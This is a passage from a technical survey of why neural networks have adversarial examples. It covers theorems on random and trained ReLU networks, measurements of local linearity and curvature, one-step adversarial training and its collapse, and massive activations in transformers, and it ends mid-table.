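Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the narrowing condition for networks with one hidden layer. Their network has k hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = (a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₖReLU(wₖ·x)) / √k

Each aⱼ is 1 or −1 at random, and each weight vector wⱼ has a length of about 1. With high probability, a single step along the gradient, of at most constant length, provably changes the sign of f. The proof applies when the number of units is at least about n(log n)² but less than exponential in a small power of n.

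The network's output f has a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71, whatever n and k are. Each wⱼ·x is a sum of n random terms and follows a standard normal distribution. The ReLU sets half of these values to zero, which leaves a mean square of ½. Because the signs aⱼ are random, the k contributions mostly cancel and their sum grows only as √k. Dividing by √k removes that growth.

The gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the units that are on, divided by √k. About k/2 units are on, and because their signs are random, the squared lengths of their terms roughly add. The squared length of the gradient is therefore about (k/2)/k = ½, so its length is about 0.71.

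If f were exactly linear, the distance from an input x to a change of sign would be |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is typically about 1, while an ImageNet-sized input has norm 388. The distance is short because the gradient is almost perpendicular to the input. In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x exactly, so if a gradient of the same norm pointed along x, the output would be about 274 instead of 0.71.

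Finally, the gradient hardly changes during the step. A perturbation of length 1 changes each wⱼ·x by about 1/√n, or 0.0026 for an ImageNet-sized input, so only units whose input was about that close to zero can switch. For a fixed direction perpendicular to x, the share that switch is arctan(1/√n)/π, or 0.08%. (The simpler limit that Bubeck and colleagues use gives 1.3%.) Each switch adds or removes one vector of length 1/√k, so the gradient changes by a vector of length √0.0008, or about 0.03, which is 4% of the gradient's length. A step slightly longer than the one the linear formula gives makes up for this error.

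This calculation treats the direction as fixed in advance, but the attacker chooses it after seeing the weights and might find one that switches unusually many units. Bubeck and colleagues therefore need a limit that holds for all directions at once. They lay a fine grid over the possible perturbations and show that a large change in the gradient is so unlikely at any one grid point that it probably happens at none of them. Moving from a grid point to a perturbation very close to it can switch at most 4n units. If the network has many more than n units, those 4n barely affect the gradient, which is why the theorem sets a minimum width.

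In a network with 25 million hidden units, a switching rate of 0.08% means the step crosses about 20,000 edges between regions. The gradient still changes by only a few per cent, because the function bends very little at each edge.

Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis. They also tested random networks of many sizes. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 units, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for every input they tried. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough. A step along the sum of all the vectors aⱼwⱼ would also change the sign, and because that direction doesn't depend on x, it is a universal perturbation for the network.

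### Deeper networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The layers can widen or narrow, provided the narrowest isn't too small compared with the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The proof again shows that the output is small and that the gradient is large enough to matter and hardly changes nearby.

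In a deep network, a switch in one layer also affects the layers after it. Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per hidden layer, and show that every term is small. Each term multiplies the matrices before that layer, the units that switched in it, and the matrices after it.

The proof again uses a grid to cover all directions at once. If an early layer is a bottleneck with only 100 units, everything the later layers receive lies in a space of at most 100 dimensions, however many inputs the network has. A grid over that space needs far fewer points than one over the input space, so the proof starts a new grid whenever a layer is narrower than all those before it. For each layer, the narrowest earlier layer determines how large the grid is and how far a small change in the input can spread.

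The theorem's proof assumes that in a network with ℓ hidden layers, the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log w)^(240ℓ) units, where w is the width of the widest layer and C is a constant. Even if ℓ and C are both 1 and w is 150,528, this is more than 10²⁵⁰, so no real network meets the condition. For practical sizes, the evidence comes from the experiments of Bubeck and colleagues.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the result fails for extremely deep networks. Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs. In wide layers, inputs that start perpendicular are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° apart after two. With at least n³ layers of suitable width, the output is usually almost the same for every input of a given length. Such a network gives every input the same label, so it has no adversarial examples.

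### Units without linear pieces

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, proved that a gradient step also finds adversarial examples for networks with a much broader class of units, including sigmoid and GELU units. The unit's function must be continuous, not constant, and differentiable almost everywhere, with a derivative that is continuous almost everywhere and doesn't grow too fast. The number of units must grow with n but can do so at any rate, which removes the earlier upper limits on width.

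Montanari and Wu prove that the network is close to linear along the attack's path, which is enough for a one-step attack. They don't prove this for a whole neighbourhood of the input. At x, the first layer's outputs depend only on the part of each weight vector that lies along x, so the rest of each vector remains random even after those outputs are known. Montanari and Wu use this to work out the joint distribution of the network's output at x and its output after the step, and show that the output changes by almost exactly the amount the gradient predicts.

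Piecewise linearity can't be the cause of adversarial examples in these random networks, because networks with no linear regions have them too. Bubeck and colleagues proved their theorem for smooth units as well as ReLUs. Piecewise linearity even made the ReLU proof harder, because the gradient jumps at the edge of each linear region.

The case for near-linearity is better, but near-linearity explains only why adversarial examples are easy to find. Montanari and Wu recall a separate argument for why such examples exist. If a classifier gives each of two labels to a sizable share of the points on a high-dimensional sphere, most points lie close to the decision boundary, however curved it is. Ford and colleagues used the same kind of argument for noisy images. Near-linearity also explains why one gradient step should reach the boundary, which this argument does not.

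Near-linearity alone also doesn't guarantee adversarial examples. The random-weight theorems rely just as much on the gradient being nearly perpendicular to the input, and training could change that. Tanay and Griffin had already shown with their black-and-white task that a trained linear classifier can be robust.

### The steepest slope in a random network

The theorems so far show that short adversarial perturbations exist, but not whether even shorter ones do. The Lipschitz constant provides an answer. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in a network's output to the change in its input.

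*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) estimates the Lipschitz constant of random networks with n inputs and L hidden layers. If the layers are wide enough and there are no biases, the constant is √(n ln(eL)) for the Euclidean norm, up to a fixed factor, and √n times larger for the max norm. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the estimate by only 2.4, whereas an earlier upper bound grew exponentially with depth. With biases, the new upper bound grows roughly as √L.

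In their scaling, a typical output is about as large as ‖x‖. Changing its sign therefore takes a perturbation of length at least about ‖x‖/√(n ln(eL)). A single gradient step changes the sign at a length of about ‖x‖/√n, so no attack on these networks can succeed with a much smaller perturbation.

### The solutions gradient descent prefers

Training changes the weights, so these results don't automatically hold for trained networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They assumed that all training points have length √n and are nearly perpendicular to each other. With at least one hidden unit per training point, some network labels all the points correctly and resists every perturbation shorter than a fixed fraction of √n. But gradient flow converges to networks that much smaller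 perturbations can fool.

The reason is a tendency of training called implicit bias. Earlier theorems had shown that once gradient flow labels every training point correctly, the weights keep growing but their proportions converge. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights while every training point scores at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Small weights mean a wide gap between the classes for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a network with a hidden layer.

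Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with n training points, each lying on a different axis at distance √n from the origin. Half have the label 1 and half have −1. Two networks with one unit per point both give every point a score of exactly 1 or −1, as required:

| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output of unit i | ReLU(2xᵢ·x/n − 1) | ReLU(xᵢ·x/n) |
| Input to unit i at its own point | 1 | 1 |
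| Input to unit i at any other point | −1 | 0 |
| Perturbation that changes the sign, for n = 784 | at least 14 | about 1.4 |

All the other units are far from switching on in the robust network, but they are exactly at the threshold in the network with smaller weights. There, an attacker who starts from a point labelled 1 can move slightly towards all 392 points labelled −1. A perturbation of length 2.8 raises the unit for each of these points by only 0.005, but together these units lower the score from 1 to −1.

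Many small changes add up here, as in Goodfellow's argument, but the network isn't close to linear at the training point. Moving the same distance in the opposite direction leaves the score at 1 because the 392 units stay off. The gradient is also misleading. If units at the threshold count as off, it involves only the point's own unit and puts the boundary 28 away, twenty times the actual distance. So a network can be vulnerable to small perturbations because its function bends at the starting point.

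The general theorem covers every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label. If the two classes are the same size, it points from the average of one class to the average of the other. The same perturbation, added or subtracted, works for every training point and for every network that gradient flow could reach. The theorem therefore predicts universal perturbations and transfer between networks.

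Its main restriction is that the training set can have at most about n points if they are perpendicular and about √n if they are random. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets of random points with up to 1,000 inputs. Even with n^1.5 training points, a single small perturbation changed the label of every point whose score was close to the minimum, which was at least 92% of the points. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the labels were random too, so the networks could only memorize the training points.

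*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) applies the same first-order conditions to clustered data, which the main theorem of Vardi and colleagues excludes. It links the implicit bias to both good performance on new data and poor robustness.

### Directions missing from the data

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found another way ordinary training can leave a network vulnerable. Suppose all the training images lie in a linear subspace with n − ℓ dimensions, where n is the dimension of the input. Each step of gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector by a linear combination of the training images, so the part of the vector perpendicular to all of them keeps its random starting value. That part has no effect on genuine images, but an attacker can use it to change the network's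 output by moving an image out of the subspace.

If half the units are on and half the dimensions are missing from the data, the gradient in the missing directions almost always has a length of at least 0.35. A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a short perturbation in the missing directions changes the label. This theorem requires far more missing dimensions than hidden units. For an input with 784 values, it applies only to networks with at most three hidden units.

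This is boundary tilting without overfitting, because the tilt is left over from the random starting weights. Smaller starting weights therefore reduce it. A penalty on large weights also reduces it, by shrinking the unused part of the weights a little at every training step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. PGD attacks then needed larger perturbations in the missing directions, but attacks within the 32 dimensions were almost unaffected.

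Real images fit the assumption only roughly. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 of the 784 dimensions hold 95% of the variance in MNIST, and that 216 of the 3,072 hold 95% in CIFAR-10. The other directions hold the remaining 5%, so training may still change the weights along them.

The two theorems about trained networks also differ on whether the perturbations transfer between networks. The perturbation that Vardi and colleagues found depends only on the training data, so it works on separately trained networks. The one that Melamed and colleagues found comes from the starting weights, so for a network with a different random start it would point in a nearly perpendicular direction. Starting weights that remain after training could explain perturbations that fool only one network, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs, but not those that transfer.

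### How large a robust network must be

If robust networks needed impossibly many weights, that would explain adversarial examples without any flaw in training. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) studied how many parameters (weights and biases) a ReLU network needs to fit any N training points and give the correct label everywhere within a certain distance of each. They express this distance as a fraction ρ of the largest possible, which is half the smallest distance between two points with different labels.

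When ρ is at most 1/(5N√n), about √N parameters are enough to fit the points robustly, ignoring logarithmic factors. Fitting them without any robustness takes just as many. But for 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, this limit on ρ is only about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Above the limit, the number of parameters in the paper's construction grows with ρ, reaching about Nn²ρ⁴ for large ρ.

They also proved that for some datasets the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² min(N − 1, n) units. The proof uses a dataset with one point at the origin and one on each axis. The axis points share a label that differs from the origin's. If the first layer has m units, there are at least n − m independent directions in which an input can move without changing the layer's output. If m is too small, a line from the origin along some combination of these directions passes close to an axis point. The network then gives the same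 output to an input near that point and an input near the origin, although their labels should differ.

With ρ = 0.5 and CIFAR-10's dimensions, the first layer needs at least 768 units, which is not many for an image classifier. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the whole network needs at least 2 million parameters, while the construction uses about 30 billion. The number of parameters needed for substantial robustness is therefore still unknown.

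In the setting of Vardi and colleagues, gradient flow fails to find the robust network whatever the width, so size isn't the obstacle. This fits Goodfellow's view that ordinary training doesn't require solutions to be robust, but the cause in the proof is a bias toward small weights rather than units that are too linear.

### From these theorems to natural images

None of these theorems covers a convolutional network trained on photographs. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity of random networks. For a given classifier, only measurements on the trained network can settle this. Melamed and colleagues point out that theorems about random weights may explain why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples before training, but not why they remain vulnerable afterwards.

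Adversarial perturbations often transfer between trained networks, which suggests that training does more than preserve the weakness networks have with random weights. The gradients of two independent random networks are nearly perpendicular, so a step that changes the sign of one network's output hardly affects the other's. Training must therefore give separate networks some harmful directions in common, and the random-weight theorems can't explain where those directions come from.

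The theorems about trained networks make assumptions that photographs don't satisfy. Brightness values are never negative, so two unprocessed photographs usually have a large positive dot product and are far from perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues also prove vulnerability only at training points and only in the limit of infinite training time. In their experiments, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than is usual for an image classifier.

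## Measuring and changing the linearity of trained networks

To see how linear a trained network is near an image, one can move the image along a straight line and plot the logits. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a handwritten 4 and an ordinary maxout network, adding the FGSM perturbation scaled by a range of positive and negative values of ε. The plotted logits formed long straight segments joined at bends. The network gave the right label only in a narrow interval around the original digit, and gave wrong labels over a wide range of ε outside it. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, the line would have repeatedly entered and left them.

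But the plot covers only one digit, and on that scale it would hide any small bends.

### Finding every piece along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the plot with a calculation that finds every linear piece. A convolution keeps a straight line straight, so it adds no breaks. A ReLU layer adds a break wherever a unit's input crosses zero. If that input is q at the start of the line and r at the end, and q and r have opposite signs, the break lies a fraction q/(q − r) of the way along.

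The FGSM step in the two-input network goes from (1, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.2). The first unit's input falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so the unit turns off 0.5/0.6 = 83% of the way along. The second unit's input stays at 0.5, so that unit doesn't switch and the line has two pieces. In a deeper network, each piece enters the next layer as a straight segment, and we repeat the calculation for each segment.

The number of pieces along a line could grow exponentially with the number of layers, but most units never switch along a given line. Computing the pieces often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, though it took over an hour for large ImageNet networks. On three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, lines from a black image to a test photograph had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur could typically estimate the average gradient along such a line to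 within 5% from the gradients at 140 to 270 evenly spaced points.

They then compared the line from an image to its FGSM version with lines of the same length in random directions. For one group of normally trained networks, the FGSM line had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length in the median case, but the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the lines. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients on the later pieces by more than 250% on average, with each piece weighted by its length.

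### What the linear explanation needs

The linear explanation doesn't require an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur took it to assume this, and because the assumption is false for the networks they tested, they concluded that they had falsified the explanation. But Goodfellow and his co-authors also applied their argument to sigmoid networks, which have no linear regions. And in the large random network described in the previous section, a step crosses about 20,000 edges while the gradient changes by only a few per cent. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the assumption is "stronger than necessary" and that a reasonably constant gradient would be enough.

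Their figure of 250% is more damaging, because it suggests that the tangent at the image predicts the loss badly. But a change in the gradient's length affects an attacker differently from a change in its direction. If the gradient grows to 3.5 times its original length without turning, it has changed by 250%, but the FGSM step is still the best one available.

Softmax alone can cause growth of this kind. Suppose a network with two classes has exactly linear logits, and the correct logit starts 5 above the other. The wrong class then has probability 0.0067 at the image and 0.5 at the decision boundary. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it grows about 75-fold between the two points. If the 250% refers to the gradient of the loss, which FGSM uses, it may be a poor measure of how linear the logits are.

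FGSM can work even when the gradient changes direction along the step. For any step δ, the rise in the loss equals the average of δ·g along the path, where g is the gradient at each point, so the attack can succeed even on strongly curved functions. The linear explanation requires more than this, because the gradient must change little enough that the slope at the original image accounts for most of the rise in the loss.

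Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, looked for this kind of linearity in three ImageNet networks. They first fed the perturbation to the network on its own and found that the resulting score was unrelated to the change in score the perturbation caused when added to a photograph. The networks are therefore not linear over the whole input space, but an attack stays close to the photograph, and there the linear explanation did better. They drew a straight line between the score of the original photograph and its score with twice the perturbation added. At the halfway point, this line came much closer to the true score. This test doesn't use the gradient at the photograph, so it doesn't measure how well the tangent predicts the score.

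Luo and colleagues suggest that networks are locally linear only for changes to an object they have recognised, because the units that respond to it are already on. A perturbation restricted to the box around the object lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation. Restricting it to the background left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. However, one of their two attacks already concentrated its changes on the object, so its perturbation of the background was weaker.

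### Where the decision boundary bends

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of two convolutional networks' decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The boundaries were almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in the rest. The researchers then computed the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted 200 directions that these images shared. The boundaries also curved in the leading shared directions near images that hadn't been used to find those directions.

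The 200 directions span about 6.5% of the input space's dimensions, so a random perturbation has a component in them of about 0.25 times its length. For adversarial perturbations, the ratio was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other. Noise confined to the shared directions also changed more labels than noise perpendicular to them.

This helps explain why the boundary looked flat in the earlier experiments with random slices. Random directions lie mostly outside the curved directions, whereas adversarial perturbations tend to overlap with them. The finding is also consistent with the extra linear pieces that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted along FGSM lines. But it doesn't show that the network bends along an attack's path, because the shortest perturbation for an image meets the boundary at a right angle, while the curved directions at that point run along the boundary. The overlap arises because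 one image's perturbation resembles the curved directions near other images.

### A classifier with little linearity

If linearity makes networks vulnerable, less linear classifiers should resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which recognises a digit by its closeness to stored centres. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 still made it mislabel 55.4% of MNIST digits. But its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits and 97.6% for the maxout network's mistakes. Rejecting low-confidence predictions would therefore remove nearly all of the radial basis function network's mistakes on the altered digits.

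The comparison may overstate the radial basis network's robustness. A one-step attack is a weak test of a strongly nonlinear classifier, because the gradient at the original image is a poorer guide to the classifier's behaviour at the end of the step. The network's units also each respond only near one stored centre, so they can't recognise a digit that has moved or changed shape much. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried deeper networks with similar units, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its training images.

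### One-step training and its collapse

Adversarial training was more practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of its losses on each original digit and the FGSM version of that digit, which lowered the error rate under FGSM to the 17.9% reported earlier. In a larger network, this training also reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. The trained network's average confidence on the adversarial examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

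FGSM perturbations made for an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network on 19.6% of digits, slightly more than the 17.9% for perturbations made with its own gradient. Athalye and colleagues later listed a black-box attack beating a white-box attack as one sign of misleading gradients. The difference here is too small to prove that the gradients were misleading, but Goodfellow and his co-authors had no many-step attack to check this with.

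In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed that one-step adversarial training can fail suddenly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 8/255. For about 23 epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step found perturbations almost as harmful as those from many steps. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

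Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The training penalises high loss only at the point where the FGSM step ends. A network can keep that loss low by becoming less linear near the image, so that the gradient there leads to a harmless point even though adversarial examples remain nearby.

To follow the change, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The average cosine is 1 for a linear function and close to 0 when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Unlike the 250% figure, the cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length. The average dropped sharply when the collapse happened. The collapse also happened in a small network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters. In an extreme case, one filter was enough to make the network highly nonlinear near the images.

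Earlier work had delayed the collapse by starting each FGSM step from a random point, on the theory that this made the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start helped only up to a budget of 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero. They also tested the theory by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed to a corner of the allowed box, which removes that variety. The network still had 50.6% accuracy under attack, about the same as with ordinary PGD training.

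They concluded that the random start helps because it makes the total perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 worked about as well. When they stopped training before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% with the shorter step, 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step alone.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at the image and at the random point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse even at large budgets and brought one-step training close to training with ten-step PGD. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplified the method by comparing logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. It also found that adding noise to the images prevented the collapse without any comparison. The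 paper attributes the noise's effect to improved local linearity and rules out the greater variety of training images as the reason.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, found the same link when they varied the number of PGD steps used in training. They measured local linearity by the largest error that the tangent makes in predicting the loss anywhere within the budget:

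γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g|, over all δ within the budget.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with γ given only to the nearest power of ten.

| PGD steps in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under strong attack | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | 0.1 |

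In the two most nonlinear networks, nonlinearity protected against attacks as weak as the ones used in training, but the networks had no robustness to stronger attacks.

### Why robust networks are more linear

Researchers keep finding that robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones, although the linear explanation seems to predict the opposite. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer pieces along the same distance in robustly trained networks. The difference was largest for networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses provable limits on the worst case. In the experiment that compared FGSM lines with random ones, the median ratio also fell to 1.22 for networks trained on PGD images and to 0.98 for those trained with DiffAI.

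Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found the same pattern in the curvature of the loss in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). They measured how much the gradient of the loss changed over a short but finite step, because derivatives at a single point miss the bends in a ReLU network. Training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 20 more passes on adversarial images made with DeepFool greatly reduced this curvature.

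The table shows the network's accuracy under attack before and after the extra training, at a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, max norm | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The first column gives a direct estimate of how much accuracy an ordinary network loses to a single step. A network of this design labels 94.9% of photographs correctly without an attack, so FGSM accounts for about 60% of the lost accuracy and recomputing the gradient accounts for the rest. The initial slope therefore explains most of the damage but leaves a large part unexplained, even at half the usual budget. After the extra training, the network was harder to fool, but one step worked almost as well as twenty.

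Two properties determine how far an attacker has to go: how steep the loss is at the image, and how quickly the slope changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues separate them in a theorem that treats the loss as a quadratic function near the image. Let c be the rise in the loss that changes the label, g the Euclidean length of the gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The shortest successful perturbation then has a length of at least

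(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1),

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the most curved direction. When ν is zero, the distance is simply c/g. With c = 1, the formula gives these distances:

| Slope g | Curvature ν | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.65 |

In the two cases without curvature, the loss is perfectly linear, but one distance is four times the other. So a linear function can be fragile or robust, depending on its slope. Curvature shortens the distance at either slope, and shortens it most where the slope is shallow. In the last row, an attacker who considered only the slope would expect a distance of 4 units, but the true distance is 0.65. Similarly, when one-step training collapses, the network has harmful points much closer than one would estimate from the gradient.

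The damage in Goodfellow's argument is ε‖g‖₁, which depends on the size of the gradient, whereas linearity means only that the gradient stays the same from place to place. Robust training has to keep the gradient small throughout the perturbation budget, and a gradient that stays small everywhere can't change much, so robust networks tend to be more linear than ordinary ones. This is consistent with the dot-product argument, but it contradicts the advice to make networks less linear, unless the extra nonlinearity keeps the gradient small across the whole budget.

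Experiments that change the size of the gradient can easily be mistaken for tests of linearity. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues used a stronger penalty on large weights to try to reduce a network's linearity. The effect on accuracy under FGSM was inconclusive, but the networks' confidence clearly changed with the penalty. Rescaling the logits would produce this result, because halving them all halves their slopes and lowers the network's confidence without moving any decision boundary. To make a network more robust, training has to reduce the slopes relative to the gaps between logits.

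### Training for a flatter loss

If low curvature contributes to robustness, training for it directly should help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a method called CURE, which penalises the change in the gradient over a short step in the FGSM direction. CURE does not train the network to classify the perturbed images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with and without a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

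| Training | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |

Misleading gradients don't explain the gain. A larger CURE network had 41.4% accuracy under the same attack, 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD, and 44.5% under an attack that used no gradients. Qin and colleagues later ran a stronger attack on a published CURE network, which kept 37.6% accuracy.

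Qin and colleagues built their own method on a simple inequality. For any perturbation δ within the budget, the loss can change by at most

|δ·g| + γ.

The first term is the change the gradient predicts, and the second is the largest error in that prediction. Their training method penalises both terms, measuring them at the point where the tangent is least accurate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it gave 52.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training of the same network. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 47.0% and 39.7%. The method needed two gradient steps per image instead of 30, which cut the training time from 36 hours to 7. On ImageNet at 16/255, both methods left accuracy at about 6%.

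Penalising only γ, with two gradient steps, gave a CIFAR-10 network 44.5% accuracy under strong attack, whereas adversarial training with two steps gave zero. A constant gradient seems to be enough for robustness, whatever the gradient's size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their experiments, calling linearity "the source of increased robustness".

But both methods penalise nonlinearity in the loss, and the loss is nonlinear when the logits change a lot, even if the logits are perfectly linear. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit is 2 higher than the other. If an attack reduces this gap by 4 along a straight line, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13, but the tangent gives 0.60, an error of 1.52. If the logits are a quarter as steep, the same attack reduces the gap by 1, and the error is 0.07. Making the logits less steep has reduced the measured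 nonlinearity by a factor of more than 20.

Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this for cross-entropy. If γ is small, the change in loss predicted by the gradient must also be small, provided that the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability and a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. Penalizing γ alone therefore also penalizes steep slopes. These experiments show that flattening the loss improves robustness, but they can't show that a constant gradient would improve it without also being small.

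### Larger linear regions

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, added a penalty that works on the linear regions themselves. One part applies when a training image is too close to the edge of its region. The other applies when the image is too close to, or on the wrong side of, the decision boundary given by that region's formula.

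Increasing the distance to the boundary reduces the slope relative to the gap between logits, as robustness requires. Increasing the distance to the region's edge keeps the formula, and so the slope, constant over a larger area. Because a region can have as many edges as the network has units, the method pushes away several of the nearest edges at a time, then gradually narrows to the closest.

In ordinary networks, the regions around images are usually too small for the one-region formula to give the smallest adversarial perturbation. After training with the new penalty, Croce and colleagues could calculate the exact minimum for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset. The method improved the robustness they could prove on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

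Both parts of the penalty were necessary for good guarantees. Moving the decision boundary away without enlarging the regions wasn't enough, and networks with adversarial training alone often had no useful guarantee. Those networks may still have been hard to attack, because a solver can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Large regions mainly make a network easier to analyse. A linear classifier, whose single region covers the whole input space, can still have adversarial examples close to every image.

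### Smooth units

Designers can also remove the linear pieces by replacing ReLUs with smooth units. The evidence suggests that smoothness mostly helps the training, whereas removing the pieces should make a network much more robust if they themselves caused its weakness to adversarial examples.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that adversarial training gets poor gradients from ReLUs because their slope changes abruptly from 0 to 1. The paper tests this by using the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass while keeping ReLUs in the forward pass. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary gradients had 33.0% accuracy under attack. Using the smooth curve's slope made the network more robust, whether it was used to compute the perturbations or to update the weights. These networks were still piecewise linear, so the improvement can't have come from removing piecewise linearity.

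Qin and colleagues compared ReLUs with softplus units, which replace the corner of a ReLU with the smooth curve ln(1 + eᶻ). Under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks were 46.9% accurate with ReLUs and 49.8% accurate with softplus. With TRADES, a related training method that balances accuracy against robustness, the figures were 50.8% and 50.5%. The three-point difference disappears with TRADES, so it is too small and unreliable to explain why ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy.

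### Transformers and massive activations

Transformers are not piecewise linear, yet they are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a small vision transformer and changed its predictions on 60% of images. They also attacked two language models by slightly altering the vectors that represent the words, which changed 41% of next-word predictions in a small GPT model and 93% in the 160-million-parameter model Pythia. Someone who can only type text can't alter these vectors, so the language results are evidence about the shape of the function more than about a practical attack.

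The paper is mainly about massive activations, a handful of numbers inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed them in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in a ResNet-18 and a simple MNIST network with residual connections. They appeared late in training, as units' switching points moved away from the data and accuracy under attack rose. In the smaller networks, this happened long after accuracy on ordinary test data had levelled off.

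The proposed mechanism is easiest to see in a single ReLU, which switches only if its input x changes by at least |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If w is (0.6, 0.8), b is zero and x is (1, −0.7), this distance is 0.04. Raising the first entry of x to 100 increases the distance to 59.4. One very large entry can therefore keep many units far from switching if they all give it enough weight. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, under assumptions of this kind, large enough entries have this effect throughout a fully connected ReLU network with residual connections.

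To test for cause and effect, they set the largest activations in the three transformers to zero and compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, with accuracy on unaltered inputs in brackets.

| Network | Intact | Largest zeroed | Random zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 39.8% (71.9%) | 21.9% (59.4%) | 38.8% (71.7%) |
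| GPT | 59.4% (63.5%) | 2.0% (26.0%) | 57.3% (63.7%) |
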